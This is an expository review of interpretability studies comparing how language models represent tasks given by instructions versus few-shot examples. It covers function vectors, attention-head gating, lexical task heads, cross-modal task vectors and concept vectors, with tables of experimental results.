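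A list of 20 heads also suits few-shot prompts better than instructions. In the two model sizes above, the top 20 few-shot heads had average causal effects 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of the top 20 instruction heads. When Davidson and colleagues extended both lists to 100 heads, the ratio of the averages fell to between 1.8 and 3.4, and the ratio of the medians to between 1.0 and 1.9. A few heads account for much of the effect of examples, while the effect of instructions is spread across many heads that each contribute a little. The instruction heads ranked 15th and 25th may therefore be nearly tied, and a cutoff at 20 will leave out some that matter about as much as those it includes.

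Language models may not have a single mechanism for following instructions. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) trained probes on the internal states of three instruction-tuned models across nine tasks and concluded that the models have no universal instruction-following mechanism.

The lists also combine all tasks, so a shared head might carry different information under the two kinds of prompt. Davidson and colleagues compared the average outputs of the shared heads using cosine similarity and found that instructions and examples produced more similar outputs in later layers. But the outputs from short and long instructions were more similar to each other than to the outputs from examples. As with any cosine similarity, some of these similarities could reflect the format of the prompt rather than the task.

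### Using one list to read the other prompt

A function vector is built from a list of attention heads and those heads' average outputs. Davidson and colleagues took the heads found with instructions and summed their average outputs on few-shot prompts, then did the reverse. This method comes from brain imaging, where researchers use one task to locate a region and another to record from it.

Every mixed vector was less accurate than the matched ones. The loss was usually smaller when the vector was built from the instruction heads' outputs on few-shot prompts, though not for base models tested on shuffled examples. Control vectors built from heads with almost no causal effect did no better than adding nothing, and those built from the heads with the most negative effects often did worse.

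The heads' causal effects help explain the asymmetry. The table gives the average effect of each list on the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Few-shot prompts, few-shot heads | Few-shot prompts, instruction heads | Instruction prompts, instruction heads | Instruction prompts, few-shot heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
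| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads affect few-shot prompts (the second column of numbers) more than few-shot heads affect instruction prompts (the last column). Davidson and colleagues argue from this that following instructions relies on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples do little for instructions. They suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability and that post-training adds another way to do the task.

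The asymmetry depends on measuring effects in absolute terms. On few-shot prompts, the instruction heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have 25% of the effect of the few-shot heads. On instruction prompts, its few-shot heads have 28% of the effect of the instruction heads. In the base Llama-3.2-3B, the figures are 21% and 50%. The few-shot heads transfer better in all four models when effects are measured relative to those of the heads selected for each prompt. The two kinds of prompt start from different baselines, so it isn't clear whether the absolute or relative comparison is fairer. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is therefore better evidence for the asymmetry, although it has an exception.

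### Do the two vectors carry different information?

If instructions and examples produce different task representations, a model might benefit from having both. Davidson and colleagues added the two vectors at the same layer, which gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in three of their four main models. The exception was again the base Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors didn't seem to interfere with each other, although the team had extracted them separately.

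However, adding a second vector also makes the intervention stronger. Suppose the few-shot vector is (3, 0). Adding an instruction vector of (2, 0) gives (5, 0), which is a stronger version of the same signal. Adding an instruction vector of (0, 2) gives (3, 2), which contains something new. Accuracy could rise in both cases.

To separate these explanations, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. In some models and settings, this worked about as well as adding both vectors, or even better, so at least part of the benefit comes from strength alone. Doubling matched the combination less often when they tested vectors outside the setting used to find them, and less closely when they chose the best layer for each intervention. This suggests that the two vectors carry some complementary information, but they left open how much. This is some of their weaker evidence that the two representations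 differ.

### What post-training changes

The Allen Institute released a version of OLMo-2 7B from each stage of post-training, the process that turns a base model into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns to imitate written answers, and in *direct preference optimisation* it learns to favour the better of two answers. The final stage uses reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues could extract good few-shot vectors from all four versions, including the base model. Instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation, but reinforcement learning added little.

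The model's accuracy when given actual instructions hardly changed over the same stages. With the five best instructions per task, the base model scored 82.4% and the final model 83.6%. Fine-tuning made the instruction vector more effective without making the model much better at these tasks. However, this result comes from one family of models, and the five best instructions are an easier test than average ones.

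The location of the heads also differed between base and post-trained models. In the base Llama models, the heads found only with instructions were several layers deeper on average than those found only with examples, but in the post-trained versions the two groups were at almost the same depth. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) also found that post-training changes where models represent instructions. For an antonym task, the layers that contributed most were usually around 14 or 15 in post-trained models but 0 and 1 in the base model. This shift is in the opposite direction, but the study looked at different internal states, so the two results needn't conflict. It also reported that models build the vectors for different instructions with nearly identical circuits in the early layers, and that the circuits become specific to the task only later.

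Davidson and colleagues then added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy on bare queries rose almost to the level that the vectors reached in the post-trained models. In the Llama-3.2 models, the effect was small or slightly negative. Where the method worked, the base model's later layers could already use a post-trained instruction vector, even though the base model's own instruction vectors were weaker. Post-training therefore probably improved mainly how the model turns an instruction into a task representation, and left the later steps largely unchanged. The experiment doesn't test whether those later steps also changed in ways that don't affect how they use the vector.

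### Switching off one kind of prompt

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can lose the ability to use one kind of prompt but still use the other.

Their method multiplies the output of every attention head by a *gate*, a number between 0 (head off) and 1 (head fully on). The model's own weights stay fixed. An optimiser adjusts only the gates, to make the right answers as probable as possible. It minimises

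loss = −Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ · Σ σ⁻¹(G_j),

where G is the full set of gates, the first sum is over the training prompts and the second is over the heads. The function σ⁻¹ (the inverse sigmoid, clipped to avoid extreme values) increases with the gate, so a positive λ gently pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed.

The second term distinguishes heads that help from heads that make no difference. Without it, a gate could stay open only because nothing pushed it shut. Nam and colleagues first fitted the gates with λ = 0, then continued the fitting twice, once with λ positive and once with λ negative. A gate that stays open in both runs belongs to a *facilitating* head, which the model needs for the task. A gate that stays closed in both belongs to an *interfering* head, which makes the model worse at the task. If the gate opens in one run and closes in the other, the head is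 *irrelevant*.

To compare instructions with examples, they changed the objective. The *contrastive* version has one set of prompts to retain and another to forget. Leaving out the λ term, it is

contrastive loss = −Σ log P(y | x; G) over retained prompts + Σ log P(y | x; G) over forgotten prompts.

The optimiser lowers this loss by making right answers likely on the first set and unlikely on the second. Suppose that, for an invented pair of prompts, the untouched model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in both formats. The two terms cancel and the loss is 0. If some setting of the gates gives 0.8 on the retained prompt and 0.01 on the forgotten one, the loss is 0.22 − 4.61 = −4.39. If the two formats needed exactly the same heads, no setting of the gates could produce such a gap.

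Nam and colleagues tested one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on six of Todd and colleagues' tasks, with ten examples in each few-shot prompt. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. Gates fitted and tested on capitals might damage something specific to capitals, but if gates stop few-shot prompting from working on a task they weren't fitted on, they must be acting on something more general.

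On the singular-to-plural task, the ungated model scored 98% with both instruction and few-shot prompts. Gates fitted to forget instructions cut instruction accuracy to 0% but few-shot accuracy only to 92%. Gates fitted to forget examples cut few-shot accuracy to 0%, but they also cut instruction accuracy to 21%.

When the gates disabled few-shot prompting, instruction prompts still worked on three of the six tasks. When the gates disabled instructions, few-shot prompts still worked on four.

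| Held-out task | Instructions hold up when examples are forgotten | Examples hold up when instructions are forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | Yes | Yes |
| Present to past tense | Yes | Yes |
| Country to capital | Yes | No |
| Capitalising a word | No | Yes |
| Singular to plural | No | Yes |
| Antonyms | No | No |

The circuits for instructions and examples separated in both directions on only two tasks. Nam and colleagues conclude that the circuits *may* be separable at the level of heads, depending on the task.

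Each instruction prompt contained a description of the task and one worked example, so the comparison is between ten examples without a description and one example with a description. This makes the 0% on instruction prompts harder to interpret. If the gates had removed only the model's ability to read a description, one might expect the example to help a little. Perhaps one example isn't enough for this model, or perhaps the gates responded to another difference between the formats, such as the number of examples.

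A successful separation also gives little information about how much the two mechanisms share. Suppose few-shot prompts and instructions each depend on ten heads, nine of which are the same. Closing the gate on the one head that only few-shot prompts need would be enough to break few-shot prompting while leaving instructions intact. The experiment shows that each kind of prompt can depend on heads the other doesn't need, but the head counts from Davidson and colleagues are more informative about how many such heads there are.

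### The same prompts can give different circuits

Head counts are also less reliable because the role assigned to a head can change with the random seed used for the fit. Nam and colleagues repeated their basic method with ten seeds in four Llama models, on three other datasets covering syntax, common-sense questions and mathematics. With a score of 0.5 or more as the threshold, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few kept the same role in every run.

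The figures for facilitating heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model in the contrastive experiment, were as follows.

| Dataset | Facilitating in at least one run | Facilitating in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Common sense | 68.2% | 3.0% |
| Mathematics | 74.4% | 18.3% |

Nam and colleagues infer that models contain several sets of heads that overlap little, each sufficient for a task. A head's role then depends on which other heads are active. If a circuit for capitals can use either head A or head B, one run of the search may keep A and switch off B, while the next does the opposite. A researcher who ran the search once with instructions and once with examples could find A the first time and B the second, and wrongly conclude that the prompts use different mechanisms.

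Davidson and colleagues tested each head separately and left the rest of the model intact, so their lists don't depend on where an optimiser stops. But their method can still miss heads, since restoring one does little when the task needs several together. To compare the approaches, Nam and colleagues ran Todd and colleagues' procedure on their model. The heads it identified had much higher facilitation scores than the rest, based on each head's best score over ten runs. They judge that causal mediation, the family of methods that includes function vectors, rarely picks an irrelevant head but misses many relevant ones. The top-20 lists are therefore probably right about the heads they include, but incomplete for both kinds of prompt.

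### Task inference and task execution

Both studies support the view that models *infer* the task differently from instructions than from examples. One found that the attention heads with the largest effects are mostly different for the two kinds of prompt. The other found that gates can stop one kind of prompt from working on a new task without stopping the other, at least for some tasks. The studies used unrelated procedures with different weaknesses, so the whole difference is unlikely to be an artefact. The evidence is limited to one-word tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

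Instructions and examples recruit partly different heads, but the overlap is far above chance. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that failing to find a common task representation with function vectors doesn't prove that none exists. Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads, for instance, are largely separate from the function vector heads, so a search for function vectors would mostly miss them.

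Neither study was designed to isolate *execution*, the step from Egypt to Cairo. Davidson and colleagues worked with averaged head outputs, which carry the task rather than the answer. Their results do offer indirect evidence of a shared execution stage. Instruction and few-shot vectors both work when added to a query at the same layer, and in both cases the remaining layers produce the answer. Those layers can therefore use either signal, although the two signals might activate different parts of them.

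The failures in the gating experiment support the same conclusion. If the six tasks used the same heads for execution whatever the prompt, gates that disabled one kind of prompt would sometimes damage the other too, as they did with antonyms. Nam and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their gates can't confirm it because gating a head can show that it matters but not what it does. Both studies also intervened only on attention heads. If the model looks up Cairo in its MLP blocks, neither experiment would have shown whether instructions and examples use the same blocks.

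## Is any task representation shared between instructions and examples?

Davidson and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much each one affects the answer. Yang and colleagues instead looked at what each head writes into the residual stream, and found much more overlap between instructions and examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of prompt share on average 73% of the heads whose output names the task, but only 4 of the top 20 function vector heads (20%).

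### Heads that name the task

The *logit lens* takes an intermediate state, such as the output of one head, and applies the model's final step to it. This step scores every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens lists the tokens with the highest scores. Yang and colleagues found words that describe the task among the top tokens for some heads. The table shows four of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some of their top tokens under each kind of prompt.

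| Task | Head | Top tokens with an instruction | Top tokens with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse | reverse, opposite |
| English to French | Layer 14, head 24 | France, French | French, France |
| Plurals | Layer 18, head 8 | multiple, single | trio, dozen, multiple |
| Previous item | Layer 20, head 29 | BeforeEach, after | yesterday, previous |

The few-shot antonym prompt is "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:". It doesn't contain the word "opposite", so the head can't be copying that word from the prompt.

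To find such heads systematically, Yang and colleagues wrote a list of descriptive words for each task. The list for capitals includes "city", "cities", "capital" and their variants. A head counts as a *lexical task head* for a kind of prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list for at least 10% of those prompts. The team applied this rule separately to instructions and examples, using prompts that the model answered correctly, and compared the two sets of heads.

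The rule is lenient, but chance could not explain the result. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a head with ten random top tokens would match a word on a 20-word list on about one prompt in 640, far below the required one in ten. The rule still admits some doubtful cases. For a prompt asking which company makes the Game Boy Advance, one of the listed heads gave "Quiz", "company", "itors", "ce" and "URI". The word lists are also a matter of judgement. As a check, Yang and colleagues had three commercial language models write their own lists, which led to comparable sets of heads.

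The experiments covered 17 simple tasks and 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Base models also have lexical task heads. On most tasks they have fewer than instruction-tuned models do, but the heads are largely in the same places and have similar effects on the answer. Post-training therefore seems to extend this mechanism rather than create it.

The 73% overlap needs to be compared with the overlap between different tasks. Unrelated tasks often use different lexical task heads, but similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, share many. A shared head produces different words for different tasks. Its words match between instructions and examples, but the selection rule partly guarantees this by using the same list to pick heads for both. Testing whether the head's outputs under instructions and examples are interchangeable requires an intervention.

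### Does the shared signal affect the answer?

Yang and colleagues used the patching test described at the start, which inserts averaged head outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". They kept the patched heads and the receiving prompts fixed and varied only whether the outputs came from few-shot prompts or from one of several wordings of the instruction. They also scaled the outputs to see how accuracy changed with signal strength.

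The heads' outputs on instruction prompts and on example prompts raised accuracy by similar amounts. The same heads' outputs on prompts for a related task, such as currencies, raised it much less. This is the strongest evidence for a shared task representation because it compares the effects of the heads' outputs, not just the heads' locations.

Patching lexical task heads recovered between about 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Where recovery was low, most of the task information must travel by another route, and Yang and colleagues describe these heads as only part of the mechanism.

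The scaling factor also complicates the result, because amplifying a signal shows what later layers can respond to, which may be more than they respond to in an ordinary run. In a separate experiment, the team strengthened the heads that decode to "Python" while the model was completing JavaScript code. In their example, a factor of 1 left the output in JavaScript, a factor of 6 produced Python, and a factor of 10 made the model repeat the word "Python". At a moderate setting, the model switched to Python 90% of the time.

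It is also unclear whether the signal represents the task or only the type of answer. "Cities" fits "name the largest city" as well as "name the capital". For Japan, the answer type may be nearly enough to get the right answer, since Tokyo is both the capital and the largest city, but for Australia it wouldn't distinguish Canberra from Sydney. The currency control can't rule this out, because currencies are a different type of answer. A better control would be to patch in outputs from another task whose answers are cities. The concern is weaker for tasks where the signal is "opposite" or "previous", since those words name a relation.

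### From the task to the answer

Some heads decode to the answer instead of the task. Yang and colleagues call a head a *retrieval head* if the correct answer is among its top ten tokens on at least 10% of prompts.

One experiment tested whether lexical task heads narrow down what retrieval heads retrieve. On prompts that the model had answered wrongly, it replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with averages from successful prompts. As the scaling factor increased, more retrieval heads had the correct answer among their top tokens, and these heads added more to that answer's logit. Lexical task heads therefore influence retrieval heads, though perhaps only indirectly, through the components between them.

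The same approach partly works for two-step tasks, such as going from a national park to its country and then to that country's capital. In this example, the model has separate lexical task heads for "country" and "city". Activating both sets of heads recovered 12% to 50% of performance on three such tasks.

Instructions and examples also share retrieval heads. This overlap is less informative than the overlap in lexical task heads, because the comparison uses only prompts that the model answers correctly. Something near the end of the network has to write the correct answer, such as "Tokyo", in each run, and a few general-purpose heads could do so even if the earlier computation differed.

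### Weak signals and competing tasks

Even if both kinds of prompt use the same heads, accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. On antonyms, Llama-3.1-8B can be four times as accurate with one prompt as with another that asks for the same thing. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts activate the shared heads to different degrees.

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and those heads had larger outputs. Adding demonstrations had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the size of their outputs. These are correlations, and a clearer prompt might independently increase the heads' activity and improve the answer. The replacement experiment is better evidence because strengthening the heads corrected the answers to some of the failed prompts. But those prompts were selected for having 0% accuracy,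 so no disturbance could have lowered it, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts were corrected.

In one task, the model has to name the maker of a product. For the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the right answer is Dodge, but the model sometimes gives the film's title. Yang and colleagues interpret this as free association that the task signal was too weak to suppress.

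The signal for a different task can also outweigh the signal for the intended one. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the second pair is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the missile and the country it comes from. The model answered "America", naming a country instead of the car's maker. Yang and colleagues found that, compared with prompts that used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google", prompts with the ambiguous pair weakened the heads for naming a producer and strengthened those for naming a country.

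They found a similar pattern in a task with lists of numbers. The examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 show that the rule is to pick the even number, and the model did so 94% of the time. When they changed the second example to [4, 3] → 4, the examples also fit "pick the first number", and accuracy fell to 0%. The scoring accepted only one of the two rules, so the drop is hardly a failure of the model. The lexical evidence is also weaker here. The heads for picking the first number decoded to "first" and "beginning", but those for the even number decoded to "pair", "two" and "duo", which could describe any list of two numbers.

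This account explains some differences between prompts without requiring different mechanisms. An instruction and a set of examples could activate the same heads, one strongly and the other weakly, and give different answers. The account covers only failures in which the task signal is too weak or the wrong one. A model with a strong, correct task signal may still fail because it lacks the fact it needs, such as who built the Bluesmobile.

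### Task vectors from text and images

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested for sharing across prompts that differed more. They used models that accept both images and text, so they could specify the capital task with an instruction, with text pairs such as "Greece: Athens", or with pairs of a flag and a city.

They extracted task vectors from the final separator in the prompt, much as Hendel and colleagues did, and inserted them after new queries that did not indicate the task. The table shows the results for Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over six tasks about countries, animals and food.

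| Source of the task vector | Accuracy on text queries | Accuracy on image queries |
|---|---|---|
| Five text examples | 65% | 51% |
| Five image examples | 42% | 31% |

With no task information, accuracy on image queries was 1%. A vector from examples in one medium therefore works on queries in the other. Text examples gave a better vector than image examples for both text and image queries. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples produce a noisier vector because the model first has to recognise each flag or animal.

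Inserting the vector also worked much better than putting the same text examples in front of the image, which gave 18%. With that ordinary prompt, the model often described the image or repeated its input. The model had formed a usable task vector while reading the examples but failed to apply it to the image, so a representation can be present without affecting the answer.

Vectors from instructions were about as accurate on image queries as vectors from five text examples, and the average of the two kinds of vector did 18% better than the examples alone. This result is easier to interpret than the one Davidson and colleagues got by adding two function vectors, because an average can't be longer than the longer of the two vectors, so greater strength is unlikely to explain the improvement. Luo and colleagues believe the two vectors may carry complementary information, with the instruction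 defining the task and the examples showing the form of the answer. The improvement could also come from averaging out noise.

The vectors for capitals decode to similar words whatever their source. "Cities" and "headquarters" appear among the top five tokens for text examples, image examples and instructions. The vector from the currency instruction decodes almost entirely to symbols that aren't words, but inserting it still gave the right currency for 22% of images. A task representation can evidently work without decoding to readable words, so the logit lens will miss some task representations.

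Luo and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of prompt lead to similar task vectors. The evidence is more complete for text and image examples, whose vectors grouped by task rather than by medium when the team plotted them. The evidence for instructions is that their vectors have similar effects and mostly similar decodings. These vectors could still differ substantially from the others, since two vectors can trigger the same task while pointing in different directions. As with Hendel and colleagues' vectors, the experiment also can't identify which heads wrote the task into the residual stream.

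### What examples do to the query

The experiments so far intervened at the last token or at a separator just before the answer. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also looked at the query tokens and found a difference that those experiments would miss.

They asked base models to label sentences as expressing joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. Each sentence gives one point in the space of internal states, so each emotion forms a cloud of points. The team measured how easily a flat boundary can separate one cloud from the rest, using a quantity called *manifold capacity*:

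α = P / D*

P is the number of categories. To find D*, the experimenter projects the points at random into fewer and fewer dimensions and notes roughly how many dimensions remain when the clouds stop being separable. If five emotions need about 50 dimensions, α is 0.1. If a different prompt rearranges the points so that 25 dimensions are enough, α rises to 0.2.

In the early and middle layers, examples made the emotions easier to separate at the tokens of the query sentence, but instructions had little effect there. The effect of examples was nearly the same whether their labels were correct, shuffled or replaced by arbitrary letters, so the model was responding to the sample sentences more than to their labels. Even examples of a different task, such as labelling the topic, made the emotions somewhat easier to separate.

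At the last token, instructions increased the separation between emotions from layer 8 onwards, and examples increased it further. But the instruction gave more accurate answers than five or fewer examples did. Different sets of five examples produced accuracies from below 10% to about 60%, with almost no change in how separable the emotions were. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the information about emotion was present but not aligned with the directions that the model's final step uses to choose a word.

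These results come mainly from Llama-3.1-8B, with a repeat on Gemma 2-2B. They suggest that examples change how the model processes the query, whereas instructions mostly change what it collects at the end. However, Kirsanov and colleagues didn't alter the internal states to test whether the model uses the extra separation. They also measured how well the model distinguishes the possible answers, not how it represents the task. Finally, they tested only base models, and instructions might have more effect on how the query is processed after post-training.

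In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples can bring an existing representation into use instead of creating one. They placed fruit names on a hidden grid and gave the model a long sequence of fruits produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model then had to say which fruit was two squares to the right of another. Each demonstration was a complete problem of this kind with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy the map from a demonstration.

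Demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 base models studied most closely, a probe could recover a map of which squares were neighbours about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32. But the map lay in a different place in the space of internal states, and probes trained on runs with demonstrations failed to decode it in runs without them. Compared with erasing random directions, erasing the map's directions also harmed the answer more when the prompt had demonstrations. So the models represented the map either way but used it more when they were given demonstrations.

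The experiment fits the idea that examples can make a model rely more on something it already represents. It is only indirect evidence about instructions, because Matsutani and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and used example pairs to specify the move even in the zero-demonstration condition. The map is part of the problem's content, not a representation of which task to do. They also note that greater use of the map explains only some of the improvement, since demonstrations help the model eliminate wrong candidates too.

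### How far can one added vector go?

Using a function vector assumes that adding the same vector to every query can approximate a prompt's effect. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how good this approximation is for instructions. They gave models the same texts or images under two instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They then fitted increasingly flexible functions to map the models' internal states under the first instruction to those under the second.

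The simplest function adds a fixed vector b to the state x, giving x + b. A more flexible one, an *affine map*, also multiplies by a matrix, giving b + (x − a)M. Adding the same vector to every state leaves the distances between them unchanged. Multiplying by a matrix can change those distances, for example by bringing the states for sad stories closer together and moving them away from those for happy stories, whatever their topics.

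Across three language models and three vision-language models, the fixed vector accounted for the largest share of the change. Replacing the state at the last token of a single layer with one shifted by this vector was enough to move the model's answers noticeably towards the second instruction. The affine map improved the answers further and, unlike the fixed vector, brought the arrangement of the states close to the one that the second instruction produces. Nonlinear functions added little.

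This helps explain why function vectors work and why they fall well short of real instructions. It also means that two prompts with similar function vectors may not have the same full effect, because the vector leaves out the rearrangement. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared instructions only with other instructions, so their results don't show whether examples produce the same rearrangement.

### Why the two head counts disagree

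The simplest explanation is that the two studies counted different heads, since lexical task heads and function vector heads are largely separate. One set could differ between instructions and examples while the other is mostly shared.

The selection criteria make this split more likely. Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many tasks, so a head that matters only for capitals would rank low, whereas Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task. The cutoff at 20 function vector heads also leaves out some relevant instruction heads, while the lexical rule keeps every head that meets it.

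Because the two function vector searches use different baselines, a head that only signals the type of answer, such as "city", can score well in the instruction search but scores low in the few-shot search. If lexical task heads mostly carry the answer type, the two searches would score them differently even if the heads did the same thing under both prompts. Repeating the instruction search with a baseline such as "Name a city: Egypt", which specifies the answer type but not the relation, could test this.

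Differences in the prompts explain less than they might seem to. Yang and colleagues used six instruction templates for the task. Only one, "The capital city of Japan is", is a sentence to complete, which resembles ordinary text more than "Map a country to its capital" does. The others are questions or descriptions, including "Country -> Capital", and are close to the instructions that Davidson and colleagues used. The patching results were also similar across several of these wordings.

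Instructions and examples might instead use separate heads at an early stage and then converge on a common signal. Consistent with this, the few function vector heads that Davidson and colleagues found on both lists tended to be in later layers, where the outputs for the two kinds of prompt were also more alike. If the two do converge, adding either kind of function vector to a bare query should activate the same lexical task heads. If the vectors produce the answer without activating those heads, the two representations probably work in parallel.

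Current evidence suggests that the least shared stage is the earliest one, in which the model works out the task. The model uses different attention heads for examples than for instructions, and examples change how it represents the query in a way that instructions mostly don't. The evidence on heads is causal but limited to small models and simple tasks, and the evidence on the query is descriptive.

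Some of the task representation appears to be shared between instructions and examples. Yang and colleagues found direct evidence for this in a patching experiment, and Luo and colleagues found further support using a different method, task vectors, on different models. How much is shared depends on the task, and for some tasks the shared part may be little more than the type of answer.

Execution is probably shared more, since either kind of task signal can trigger the same answer and both kinds of prompt use many of the same retrieval heads. But this stage has been tested least directly. No experiment here swaps the outputs of retrieval heads between an instruction run and a few-shot run while holding the task signal fixed.

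## Does the mechanism change when the answer format changes?

Nearly all the prompts compared so far asked for a word or a short phrase, but a prompt can set the same task and ask for an option letter, a score out of five or an answer in another language. Function vectors for the same task differ between answer formats. If a model represented the task separately from the form of the answer, its state for "name the capital" would be much the same whether it was about to write "Cairo" or "B".

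In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. They presented examples of each concept in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B), giving each model 1,050 prompts, 50 for each concept in each format.

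The team selected heads by causal indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged the effect over all three formats. Even so, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to 0. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format, with an average similarity of 0.90 within a group. The same team's earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), had found that a change of language mattered less than a change of format. Open-ended antonym prompts in English and French still grouped together, but multiple-choice prompts formed one cluster whatever the concept.

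When Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter, the function vectors still clustered by format, so the need to produce a letter doesn't explain the clustering. However, the multiple-choice prompts also had three demonstrations instead of five and used a different template, so the answer format wasn't the only difference.

Nearly orthogonal states can still have the same effect, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another. The examples in the second set of prompts no longer showed the concept. The table gives the largest average effect that any single head in Llama 3.1 70B had on the probability of the right answer.

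| Source of the outputs | Receiving prompt | Largest effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 41 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 23 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 1 |

States from multiple-choice prompts can help a model answer open-ended questions, so they must contain usable information about the task. States from open-ended prompts barely help with multiple choice, perhaps because information about the task isn't enough to find the right letter.

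Mostly the same heads matter in each format. In the 2025 paper, adding French and multiple-choice antonym prompts to the search left 89% of the list of top 100 heads unchanged. The formats differ mainly in what those heads output, so the evidence for shared components is stronger than the evidence for similar representations.

### Finding heads by what they encode

Since causal effect did not pick out format-free heads, Opiełka and colleagues looked for them directly. They used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, which scores a head as follows:

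1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts use the same concept and 0 if they don't, ignoring the format.
4. Calculate the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the similarities and the marks.

The following invented example has four prompts, which make six pairs.

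| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Category open-ended, category multiple-choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Antonym open-ended, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
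| Antonym multiple-choice, category open-ended | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Head A's outputs are most similar for prompts that share a concept, and it scores 0.83, the highest possible score with six distinct similarities. Head B's outputs are most similar for prompts that share a format, and it scores 0. A *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. This procedure doesn't measure whether a head affects the answer.

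The two criteria select mostly different heads, but in similar layers. The last column of the next table uses the k²/N formula for the overlap between random lists.

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

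The strongest heads on each list are different, but the longer lists share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so the separation is only partial.

Concept vectors also depend partly on format. In the 2025 paper, which built them from three heads, vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Some concepts had no such vector. For "previous" and "next", the models' states grouped by the kind of list, such as weekdays or the alphabet, or by whether the items were words or letters. Opiełka and colleagues link this to models' difficulty generalising these relations to unfamiliar sequences.

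They also found that a model could form the correct concept vector and still give a wrong answer.

### Steering with function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues compared the effects of the two kinds of vector using prompts with conflicting examples. Three examples showed a concept such as antonyms, and two showed translation from English to French. Models usually continued with French. The team then added a vector for the first concept to the residual stream and measured how the probabilities changed.

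For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B originally gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the results of adding an antonym vector from each format.

| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | Start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
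| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The bracket comes from the extraction prompts, where every answer was a letter in brackets. The function vector from those prompts encoded the instruction to start a multiple-choice answer, along with whatever it encoded about antonyms. The French vector similarly encoded information about language, though not specifically about French. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much, which suggests the vectors encode something like "answer in a foreign language".

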